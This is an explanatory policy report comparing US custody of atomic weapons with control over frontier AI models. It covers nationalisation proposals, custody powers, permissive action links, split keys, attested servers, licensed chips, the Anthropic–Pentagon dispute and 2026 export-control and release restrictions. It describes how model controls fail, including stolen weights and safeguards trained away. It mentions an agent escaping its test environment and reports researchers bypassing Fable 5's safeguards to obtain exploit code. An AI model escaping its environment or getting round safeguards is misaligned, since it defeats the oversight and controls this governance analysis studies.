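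Congress loosened this monopoly when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) describes the result as private commercialisation under a single federal regulator, which was the AEC itself. Companies could build and own reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the bombs throughout, and companies had to lease reactor fuel from it until a 1964 law let them own the fuel.

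Congress could open nuclear power to commercial use and keep weapons closed because the two were physically different. The uranium in a typical power reactor has too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and enriching it further takes a large plant. A frontier model has no such dividing line, because the same weights can help a bank repair its software and help a thief break into it. Developers try to separate the uses with filters, customer checks and special versions, but these all restrict the use of one underlying product.

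### Why the monopoly was easier to create in 1946

In 1946, Congress was mainly transferring government property from the Army to a civilian agency and banning a private nuclear industry that did not yet exist, so almost nobody stood to lose a business. The government had paid for the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced. Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy secretary of energy, says President Franklin Roosevelt brought in companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide because the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the work alone. These companies worked under federal supervision, and none sold plutonium commercially.

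Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed in 2024 that the main developers, patents and investments in AI are private, and thought it was already too late for governments to monopolise the technology. The sums have grown enormously since then. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and press reports before Anthropic's stock market listing in November said it was aiming for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A government that bought both companies at those prices would pay well over $2 trillion and still not own Google, Meta or xAI.

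A government could force down the price of buying AI companies, and their share prices may fall on their own. But it would still face shareholders who can sue, employees who hold stock and businesses that have built products on the models. Even the US government's monopoly on atomic energy lasted only eight years before Congress let private companies in.

### Proposals for public ownership

The mildest proposal came from the industry. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 to give the government 5% of its shares, then worth about $42.6 billion. Under the plan, other leading developers would also contribute 5%, and a public fund might pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska's oil fund does. The plan would probably need an act of Congress. It had some precedent. The Cato Institute (2026) counted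 more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration had taken stakes since 2025.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they would pay in shares (Fortune, 2026). The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful.

But half the shares might bring much less than half the control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. A separate company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. A fund with half of the remaining votes would have about 25%, and no say over the board's majority, unless Congress overrode the company's charter. Under either proposal, the companies and their cloud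 providers would still hold the weights, so the government would not have custody.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported the remark in March 2026. He added that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

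### The case for seizing the companies

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take full ownership of the AI companies because a handful of unaccountable billionaires control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He draws much of his evidence from the industry. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Hubinger's former colleague Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned. Ackerman argues that private owners should not be making the decisions if such people are right, and that the public has no way of knowing whether they are exaggerating to raise the share price.

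Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, in which the government would buy companies whose investors were about to lose money. The socialist magazine Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does start from that possibility, and argues that taxpayers should own the industry if they rescue it. A few days after his column, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing".

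Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President give government orders priority for goods and services that national security requires. He examined the Act's limits in an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman concedes that nationalisation under the Act may be impossible. He suggests that the government could instead set contract prices low enough to be close to confiscation, or take control of companies when they ran out of money. Senators Warren and Kim have already objected to a reported Pentagon threat to use the Act against Anthropic.

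Truman lost the steel mills in 1952 because he had seized them without an act of Congress, which he had when he took over the atomic industry. A new statute could therefore remove the obstacle that stopped him, but it could not easily remove the Constitution's requirement that the government pay just compensation for property it takes. The 1946 Act provided for such compensation even for tiny amounts of plutonium.

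Ackerman's argument is stronger on who should decide than on safety. Elected officials have a better claim than company founders to decide whether the public should run a risk of extinction, but changing a model's owner does not make it easier to contain.

### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes all of these plans, from seizure to a 5% stake. He argues that officials would start choosing which companies and technical approaches survive, and that companies would compete for official favour instead of customers. One of his examples is Alfred Kahn, the economist President Jimmy Carter appointed to run the agency that set airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the agency protected the airlines so thoroughly that it was best to abolish it. In R Street's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*,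 Thierer warned that the proposed stake would have the same effect.

He also thinks state ownership would give up the private investment that put the United States ahead of China. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to keep that lead, but less so as a reply to people who think the race is the danger, since competition is one reason developers have given for not adopting stronger security on their own.

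Thierer's argument about speech has no real counterpart in the atomic case. The government's ownership of plutonium gave it no influence over what people read. If it owned a model that millions of people consult, officials could shape the model's answers on politics, history or their own conduct. Thierer points out that the administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. Officials could apply similar pressure over a chatbot's answers, and a 5% stake might be enough to do so.

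Thierer would prefer broad taxes and general regulation. These would avoid the problem of an official editor, but developers would still decide whether to build a dangerous model unless the regulation covered development as well as sale.

### What a takeover would acquire

If Congress nationalised a leading developer, the weights would be the easiest part to acquire, because the government would become the legal owner of every copy the company had. It would also inherit the weights' security problems, including copies on other companies' servers.

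Staff are harder to acquire. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and it warns in its prospectus that many joined because of its safety mission and might leave if they thought the company was abandoning it. Some might welcome public ownership for that reason, while others would go to a competitor or abroad. Poneman describes an arrangement that could help to keep them. Private contractors run the 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, with about 95,000 contractor staff under some 14,000 federal officials. A nationalised developer could likewise keep employing its staff on its own pay scales while the government owned the models.

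A government that nationalised Anthropic might not acquire the data centres the company uses. Anthropic depends heavily on computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the government would often be taking over a rental agreement. It would then have to keep paying those companies, which sell competing AI services, or nationalise parts of them as well.

Customer contracts would formally transfer, but customers could still leave. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue came through the three cloud companies' marketplaces. Foreign customers would have particular reason to reconsider. In UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues that the government's quarrel with Anthropic has already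 led some countries to think about building their own AI on Chinese open-source code. An American state monopoly would give them more reason to do so.

A takeover would not cover foreign developers' models, any copies that thieves had already taken abroad, or the published research that others can use to train their own models. Legal title to a copy on a server in another country would matter only to the extent that the country's courts and police enforced it.

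These gaps would defeat a takeover meant to keep advanced AI from the rest of the world. They matter less if the purpose is to restrain the most powerful systems, because a handful of American companies build those systems. The AEC's monopoly within the United States likewise outlasted the American monopoly on the bomb.

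## What custody of a model could mean

A government that nationalised an AI developer would own the weights of its models, but other organisations would still have considerable power over them. Cloud companies would run many of the servers, and a military department might decide who could use the copy on its network. The Atomic Energy Commission faced fewer such divisions in 1947, because keeping the cores in its vaults largely determined who could do what with a bomb. Custody of a model is easier to understand as a set of separate powers that different organisations can hold at the same time.

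### Eight powers over a model

The table lists eight of these powers and compares them with the five functions of civilian custody of atomic bombs: keeping others away, counting the bombs, delaying their use, maintaining them, and separating the holder from the user. Querying a model means sending it inputs and receiving its outputs.

| Power | Who usually holds it now | Job of atomic custody it does | How it fails |
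|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The developer, with more copies at cloud companies | Keeping others away | A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place |
| Holding the decryption keys | The developer, or a cloud company on its behalf | Keeping others away, delaying use | Someone steals the key, or copies the weights after decryption |
| Running the servers | Cloud companies, and developers with their own data centres | Separating holder from user, if the operator has no key | The operator's staff get at the weights |
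| Deciding who may query | The developer and the cloud companies that sell its models | Delaying use, separating holder from user | Customers resell their accounts, or criminals steal them |
| Changing the model or its safeguards | The developer, and anyone else with decrypted weights | Upkeep | A bad update does damage, or a thief trains the safeguards away |
| Training successors | The developer, often on rented chips | Upkeep, by keeping the capability current | Rivals train something just as good |
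| Keeping the logs | Whoever runs the servers, often with the developer | Keeping count | Intruders alter the logs, and nobody logs a stolen copy |
| Shutting the model down | Whoever runs the servers, and the developer for its own service | Delaying use, once it has begun | Other copies keep running, or users cannot do without the model |

No single power performs all five functions. Holding the weights does not delay use, even though it looks most like holding a bomb. A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still serve millions of customers. To impose the kind of delay the AEC provided, a government would need power over the servers, the keys or the list of permitted users.

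Anyone with a decrypted copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run it can query that copy, change it, decide what to log and shut it down, all without asking the developer. These actions don't affect other copies of the model.

The Military Liaison Committee's 1948 definition of custody covered only the care of existing bombs. The AEC made new bombs under a separate power that needed the President's consent each year. If custody of a model likewise excluded training its successors, the custodian would have very little control, because anyone could soon match the model being guarded.

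Cloud companies rent out chips, but they also have some control over how customers use them. Ansari notes that they can suspend a customer's account, limit its access to chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model, and that they already use such controls widely. But a customer can move to a cloud company in another country, and a developer with its own chips doesn't need anyone's permission to run them.

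### The missile crew and the arming plug

Control of atomic weapons also split into separate powers as the stockpile grew. The 1948 definition of custody included inspection and repair. By March 1967, an agreement between the AEC and the Defense Department had narrowed it to accountability for the weapons and control over their movement, their transfer and access to them, so other people could do the rest of the work.

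National Guard crews operated some of the Army's Nike Hercules missiles but could not have custody of the nuclear warheads, because the crews belonged to state forces and not to the Defense Department. Nike Hercules was an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. From 1961, Guard units took over some of the sites that defended American cities and bases, and by January 1969 they ran 44 batteries in the continental United States and all six in Hawaii. They operated the missiles under the control of active Army commanders.

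According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the Army solved this by posting about six active-duty soldiers to each site. They controlled access to the arming plug, a removable part without which the warhead could not detonate. An officer at a regional Army command kept the accounts. To release a weapon, an active Army air defence commander had to send authenticated orders to both the Guard commander and the custodians. The Guard had the missiles, the launchers and the training to use them, but could not use the nuclear warheads until the custodians handed over the plug.

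In February 1970, President Richard Nixon allowed the Guard's own full-time technicians, whom a new law had made federal employees, to replace those soldiers. The replacement freed about 280 soldiers and saved $2.3 million a year. When the deputy defence secretary asked whether the technicians might unionise, the Joint Chiefs replied that federal employees could not legally strike. Under the new rules, the state Guard could guard, store and maintain the warheads, but the technicians answered to a federal chain of command and kept the plugs out of the missiles until an active Army authority approved. The person holding the plug could now belong to the same Guard unit as the missile crew, so custody depended on whom that person obeyed.

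American custodians with allied Nike Hercules units in Europe kept the arming plug and the rocket motor igniters, and they controlled the firing console. They could not keep all the warheads locked in a bunker, because an air defence battery needs some missiles ready on their launchers at all times.

Other weapons were harder to control by withholding a part. Removing a vital component from the Thor and Jupiter missiles would have slowed a launch too much, so the United States required an American custodian to take part in the launch procedure. This was a form of two-person control, in which no one person can complete a dangerous act alone, and in this case the two people also answered to different governments.

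Custody was hardest to define for weapons on allied aircraft. In 1960, NATO began keeping some allied planes on 15-minute alert with complete American weapons on board, so American custody of these weapons depended on one soldier's ability to stop a pilot from taking off. Congressman Chet Holifield accepted that an American guard beside a parked plane was nearly as good as a guard at a bunker, but he thought custody was lost "certainly after the wheels are up." Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody earlier, when its weapon was attached to an allied plane. The Defense Department disagreed with both of them.

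### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch in a weapon's arming circuit. The switch is normally open, which blocks arming signals. An operator connects a control box to the weapon and enters a code, which reaches the switch as a series of electrical pulses. If the code is correct, the switch closes and the crew can arm the weapon in the usual way. The PAL does not fire the weapon or stop anyone from taking it.

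*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces the device to a routine briefing in 1960. Stevens worked at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, but he was not involved in this episode and relied on documents and colleagues. Sandia engineers had been looking for a safety switch for demolition charges. A missile warhead can have a switch that closes only when it senses the missile's flight, but a charge that soldiers carry into place has no such distinctive motion. Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only when it received a distinctive signal.

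Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory heard about the switch at that briefing. In December 1960 he went to Europe as scientific adviser to Holifield and other members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who were worried about the weapons on allied planes. Agnew realised that a switch designed to prevent accidents could also stop an ally, or a rogue American, from arming a weapon without permission. The committee members recommended PALs for every weapon in NATO Europe.

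Some official studies in 1961 found no need for new hardware and favored better guards. The armed services also disliked the original name, "prescribed action link", and got it changed to "permissive action link" (PAL). On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO, and the AEC received an extra $23 million. The laboratories had kits ready for some missile units within about seven months of receiving the money. Two Sandia engineers helped officers in Europe set up a system for managing the codes. Some military staff resented the device, which did not always work and which they thought civilians had forced on them.

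The early switches were noisy. A National Security Agency facility spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype's code and failed, but a Sandia engineer named John Kane then found a way to pick it by sound. Sandia then assigned people to attack its own designs. In his order, Kennedy had also asked for more advanced locks, including mechanisms that would destroy a weapon if somebody tried to bypass the link.

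PALs made dispersal safer because the code did not have to be where the weapon was. A bomb could sit on an allied aircraft, minutes from take-off, while the authority to arm it stayed with a distant American commander. An ally who overpowered the guard still could not arm the bomb. Dispersal had begun before PALs. Many weapons were already in Europe, and Kennedy had authorised more for the support of allied forces in April 1962, two months before his order on PALs. The locks restored some of the control lost through dispersal. Later plans required locks before deployment. A 1970 proposal to provide allied teams with nuclear demolition charges required a combination-lock PAL on each one before it went overseas.

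Sandia kept PALs separate from the devices that prevent accidental explosions, partly because the two should operate at different times. A crew with a valid order wants to enter the code as early as possible so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch should stay open until the last moment. Similarly, a key controls who can run an AI model, while safeguards limit what the model does once it is running. An authorised user with the key can still run an agent that escapes its test environment.

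### Splitting a key among several parties

Encrypted weights are useless without their key, just as a missile is useless without its arming plug, and in both cases somebody can keep the small item elsewhere. Developers already use a form of two-person control when they require a second employee to approve access to weights. Splitting the key with an outside party, such as a government agency, would extend this control beyond the company.

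Suppose the key is 57, chosen from the numbers 0 to 99. The developer gets a random number, say 83, and the agency gets 74. These add up to 157, and dropping the hundred gives 57. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number, because any key from 0 to 99 would still be possible. Real keys are much longer but can be split in the same way.

Another method lets any two of three parties recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two parties can draw the line from their points and read off the key, but a line through only one of the points could cross the axis at any height.

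The choice between these methods is political as well as technical. If all three parties have to agree, each has a veto, and one lost share can make the encrypted copies useless. If any two are enough, a company and its cloud provider could unlock a model over the government's objection. Requiring all three is also less reliable. If each party is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, a system that needs all three will be stuck about 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one that needs any two.

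A split key is also only as safe as the hardware that combines its shares. Engineers who combined the shares on an ordinary computer would have the complete key from then on, so the parties would need protected hardware that uses the key without ever revealing it.

Even then, the holders would control less than the holder of a PAL code does. A crew needs the code only for a bomb's single use, whereas a server needs the decrypted weights for as long as it runs and may answer millions of queries in that time. The holders would approve the start of the service but have no say over any particular use of it.

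Training runs may suit this kind of control better, because developers start few of them and plan them long in advance, so waiting a day for a signature would matter little. Ansari reviews proposals in which a large run could begin only after every required party, possibly including several governments, had signed cryptographically. He compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a prototype, and he considers the idea speculative. Its designers still have to decide, among other things, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them does not answer.

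### Servers that prove what they run

Confidential computing lets a server prove which software it is running before it receives a key. An agency with a share of the key could therefore release its share only to servers running an approved program that keeps complete logs, limits outgoing data and accepts queries only from listed users. If the operator removed the logging, the server would fail the check the next time it requested the key.

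A developer could use the same technique to prove to a regulator, for example, that it had run a particular safety test and got a particular result, without handing over the model. An outsider could then check how the company was handling the weights without having custody of them. Ansari thinks the technique still needs research before governments can rely on it for AI chips. When he reviewed the technology in April 2026, he said Nvidia's H100 could not extend this protection across several chips working together, although Nvidia had said that a later generation would. Frontier models need many chips to train and usually more than one to run.

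Its security record is also mixed. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an early version of the technology for ordinary processors, through attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Chip makers build some of the cryptography into the hardware, so owners may have to replace the chips if somebody breaks that cryptography.

Even with better chips, attestation could show only that a server loaded an approved program and an approved model, not that the model will behave well or that a listed user has a good reason for a request. Developers also change their software constantly, and every change gives the program a new fingerprint that the key's holder must approve. If an agency held the key, examining each version properly would slow the service down, while approving every version automatically would give the agency little control.

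### Chips that need a licence

A third kind of lock would be in the chip itself, which would hold a digital licence that an authority had to renew periodically. Without renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. In the most detailed design Ansari describes, each of the security circuits that could meter the chip's work would also check the licence independently and control an essential piece of the chip's logic. Another design would permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if someone tried to open its protective casing. The laboratories wanted something similar from advanced PALs.

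The authority could also make a licence depend on the chip's location. A chip can answer timed challenges from servers at known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. By one estimate, setting up and running such a system, with a few dozen servers around the world, would cost under $1 million over several years. The authority would not renew the licence of a smuggled chip whose location it could not verify.

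A milder proposal, called offline licensing, would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the commercial idea is familiar. Even at 1%, a data centre with 100,000 expired chips could do as much arithmetic as one with 1,000 working ones. That is far too little for a frontier training run but could be plenty to run a stolen model for a small group.

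Other governments may object more to giving Washington the authority to switch off chips in foreign data centres than to the technology itself. With that authority, Washington could switch chips off in a trade dispute as well as an emergency. Advocates have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding drew lessons from these cases for proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". He found that simple devices were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust because each side risked revealing secrets. A licensed chip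 is extremely complex, and a foreign buyer would want to check it for hidden controls more closely than the manufacturer would want to allow.

### A lock that stays with the weapon

The main difference between a PAL and all these measures is that a PAL is built into the weapon it disables. Each weapon has its own lock, so a thief has to defeat the lock on every weapon stolen, inside a machine that may be designed so that tampering ruins it.

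Encryption does not stay with a model in this way, because chips can only work with decrypted weights. If someone copies the decrypted weights, the copy is unencrypted and will run on any suitable machine, as will every further copy. PALs let the United States give up possession of a weapon while keeping control of its use, but a developer that gives someone decrypted weights gives up control as well as possession.

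A developer could try to build a lock into the weights, for instance by training the model to give useful answers only after a user enters a code. But the lock would be a learned behaviour like the model's other safeguards, so anyone with the weights could train it away, as people already do with those on open-weight models.

Licensed chips come closer to a PAL, because a thief who has the weights still needs hardware to run them. But the lock would control the chip rather than the model. It would apply to every program on a licensed chip, and the millions of chips already sold without a lock could still run a stolen model. Licensing might eventually make a stolen model difficult to offer to the public, but a few dozen old chips would be enough to run it in private.

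Emergency destruction is less reliable for model weights than for weapons because weights can be copied. American troops in Europe practised blowing up nuclear weapons that an enemy was about to capture, using charges fastened to the outside. Destroying a weapon in time kept it from the enemy. An operator who saw an intruder approaching the weights could wipe the server, but this would help only if the intruder had not copied anything yet. After that, it would only interrupt the service.

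### One model on two networks

Anthropic's Claude models show how the powers divide in practice, because Claude has run both in commercial clouds and on classified government networks. Open's *The Claude War* reports that Claude reached classified networks after Anthropic partnered with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024. A dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 made some of the arrangements public. The table gives the likely division for a model that runs in both settings.

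| | Commercial cloud | Classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights | Anthropic, and the cloud company's staff unless technical protections keep them out | The people who run the classified servers, unless technical protections keep them out |
| Who can query | Customers whom Anthropic or the cloud company accepts | Cleared users whom the government approves |
| Who can alter the model | Anthropic, by replacing the version that customers reach | The government decides whether to install a new version from Anthropic |
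| Who can stop it | Anthropic or the cloud company, including under a government order | The government, or a contractor on its instructions |

Anthropic has most of the power in the commercial column. It can see much of what customers do, cancel their accounts and withdraw a model. In June 2026, it suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after US officials ordered it to limit foreign access to them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The government could bring this about without holding any weights because it had legal power over a company that could stop the service.

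The Pentagon feared that Anthropic had kept too much power over Claude on the classified network. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines.

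Anthropic replied in an April 2026 court filing that it had no visibility into the deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. S&P Global reported that, at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model. The lawyer also conceded that there was no evidence Anthropic could update one without the department's consent, although an audit was still under way.

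The lawyer's remaining worry was about future updates, through which a developer keeps power after delivery. Anthropic trains the next version and decides what it will refuse to do, and those refusals go onto the classified network inside the weights. The Pentagon can test a new version before installing it, but a test may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. It can also reject the update, but then it has an ageing model. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of Claude in September, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

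Anthropic's contractual limits were weak because it could not see how the Pentagon used its model, and so could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. For the same reason, the Pentagon's fears of remote sabotage were probably exaggerated. At a Nike Hercules site, federal custodians were physically present and held the plug, but Anthropic had nobody in that position. To get such a veto, it could ask to hold part of a key that the servers had to request every month, but the Pentagon would probably not accept a lock that let a supplier switch off its software during a war.

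The Pentagon could stop Claude on its own network but found it hard to do so. When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the break with Anthropic, he promised to end the military's use of Claude immediately but allowed six months to phase it out so that critical operations would not suffer. The military was reportedly using Claude at the time to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran (Fortune, 2026). A user that depends on a model may therefore take months to give it up, even when it could technically shut the model down in minutes.

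Access to the two copies also ends differently. When Anthropic closes a commercial customer's account, the customer can no longer run the model because it never had the weights. When the Pentagon removes Claude from a classified network, someone there has to delete the files, and Anthropic cannot inspect the servers to confirm that no copy remains. The Army did not have this problem with arming plugs, because a custodian who had the plug back knew that the missile crew did not have it.

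## US government control of access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026, the US government exercised its power over frontier models mostly by deciding who could query them. Officials did this without holding the weights, starting from a short list of approved customers that the developers had already drawn up.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and held it back from general sale. Its Project Glasswing programme offered the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for defending computer systems. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak for its own cybersecurity model. At first, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

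These programmes gave defenders some time to repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool. They also made government involvement easier, because officials can review a short list of users name by name instead of writing rules for the millions of accounts that use a model on general sale.

The government's role that spring was mostly testing. NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, already had agreements giving it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In early May, Commerce announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Meanwhile, officials were arguing about whether a wider programme should be mandatory, and the dispute delayed President Trump's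 executive order on the subject for weeks.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It mainly concerns models' ability to attack and defend computers. Under section 3, officials develop classified tests of that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

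The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public gets access last. The order sets no minimum review period and no penalty for developers that don't take part.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs are most urgent, not to choose who may use a model. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the order was partly meant to widen access.

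The order's third section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what that section authorises and does not ban licensing. A later section preserves every power the law already gives a department, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Commerce could therefore require a licence under an existing statute without breaching the order's text, and it did so ten days later.

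The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on existing funds. The review could also miss important models if developers declined to take part. The Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers. That risk would be greater if the government collected the weights.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

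On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic said officials had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

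Three days later, on a Friday evening, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

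Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Even a careful business customer would have struggled to separate its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests often reach a model through other software, such as a sales platform or a coding tool, so a foreign employee might be using Fable 5 indirectly.

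Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic said this was no reason to withdraw a model. Every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If the tests were sound, the controls kept very little from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi instead.

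Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to his letter, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and substantial computing power. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke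 its commitments. The commitments were voluntary in form, but Anthropic could lose its foreign customers if it broke them.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The letter was a standard "is informed" notice, with which the department can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, although his order applied to foreigners from all countries.

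The order's legal weakness was that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

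Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code with enough effort. Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release because customers can extract the model's abilities through distillation. But it is hard to see why distillation should count as a release if reverse engineering does not.

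Export law fits model weights much better than it fits a model's answers, since giving a foreign employee the weights probably is a release. A Biden administration rule would have added weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A year later, the Commerce Department was using export law to control queries, which the law may not cover.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

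### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 was on sale, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

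Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI began a preview on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is a little milder than the press reports. It refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean officials approved the names or simply saw them. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and network defenders. It agreed to this one because it thought this was the best way to get a broader release within weeks.

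No law required OpenAI to agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general sale on 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

Accounts differed on whether the government had given permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July cited a source who said the administration had given it to OpenAI. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, had recently written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. His use of the word "approve" makes it harder to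 believe that officials were only giving advice.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

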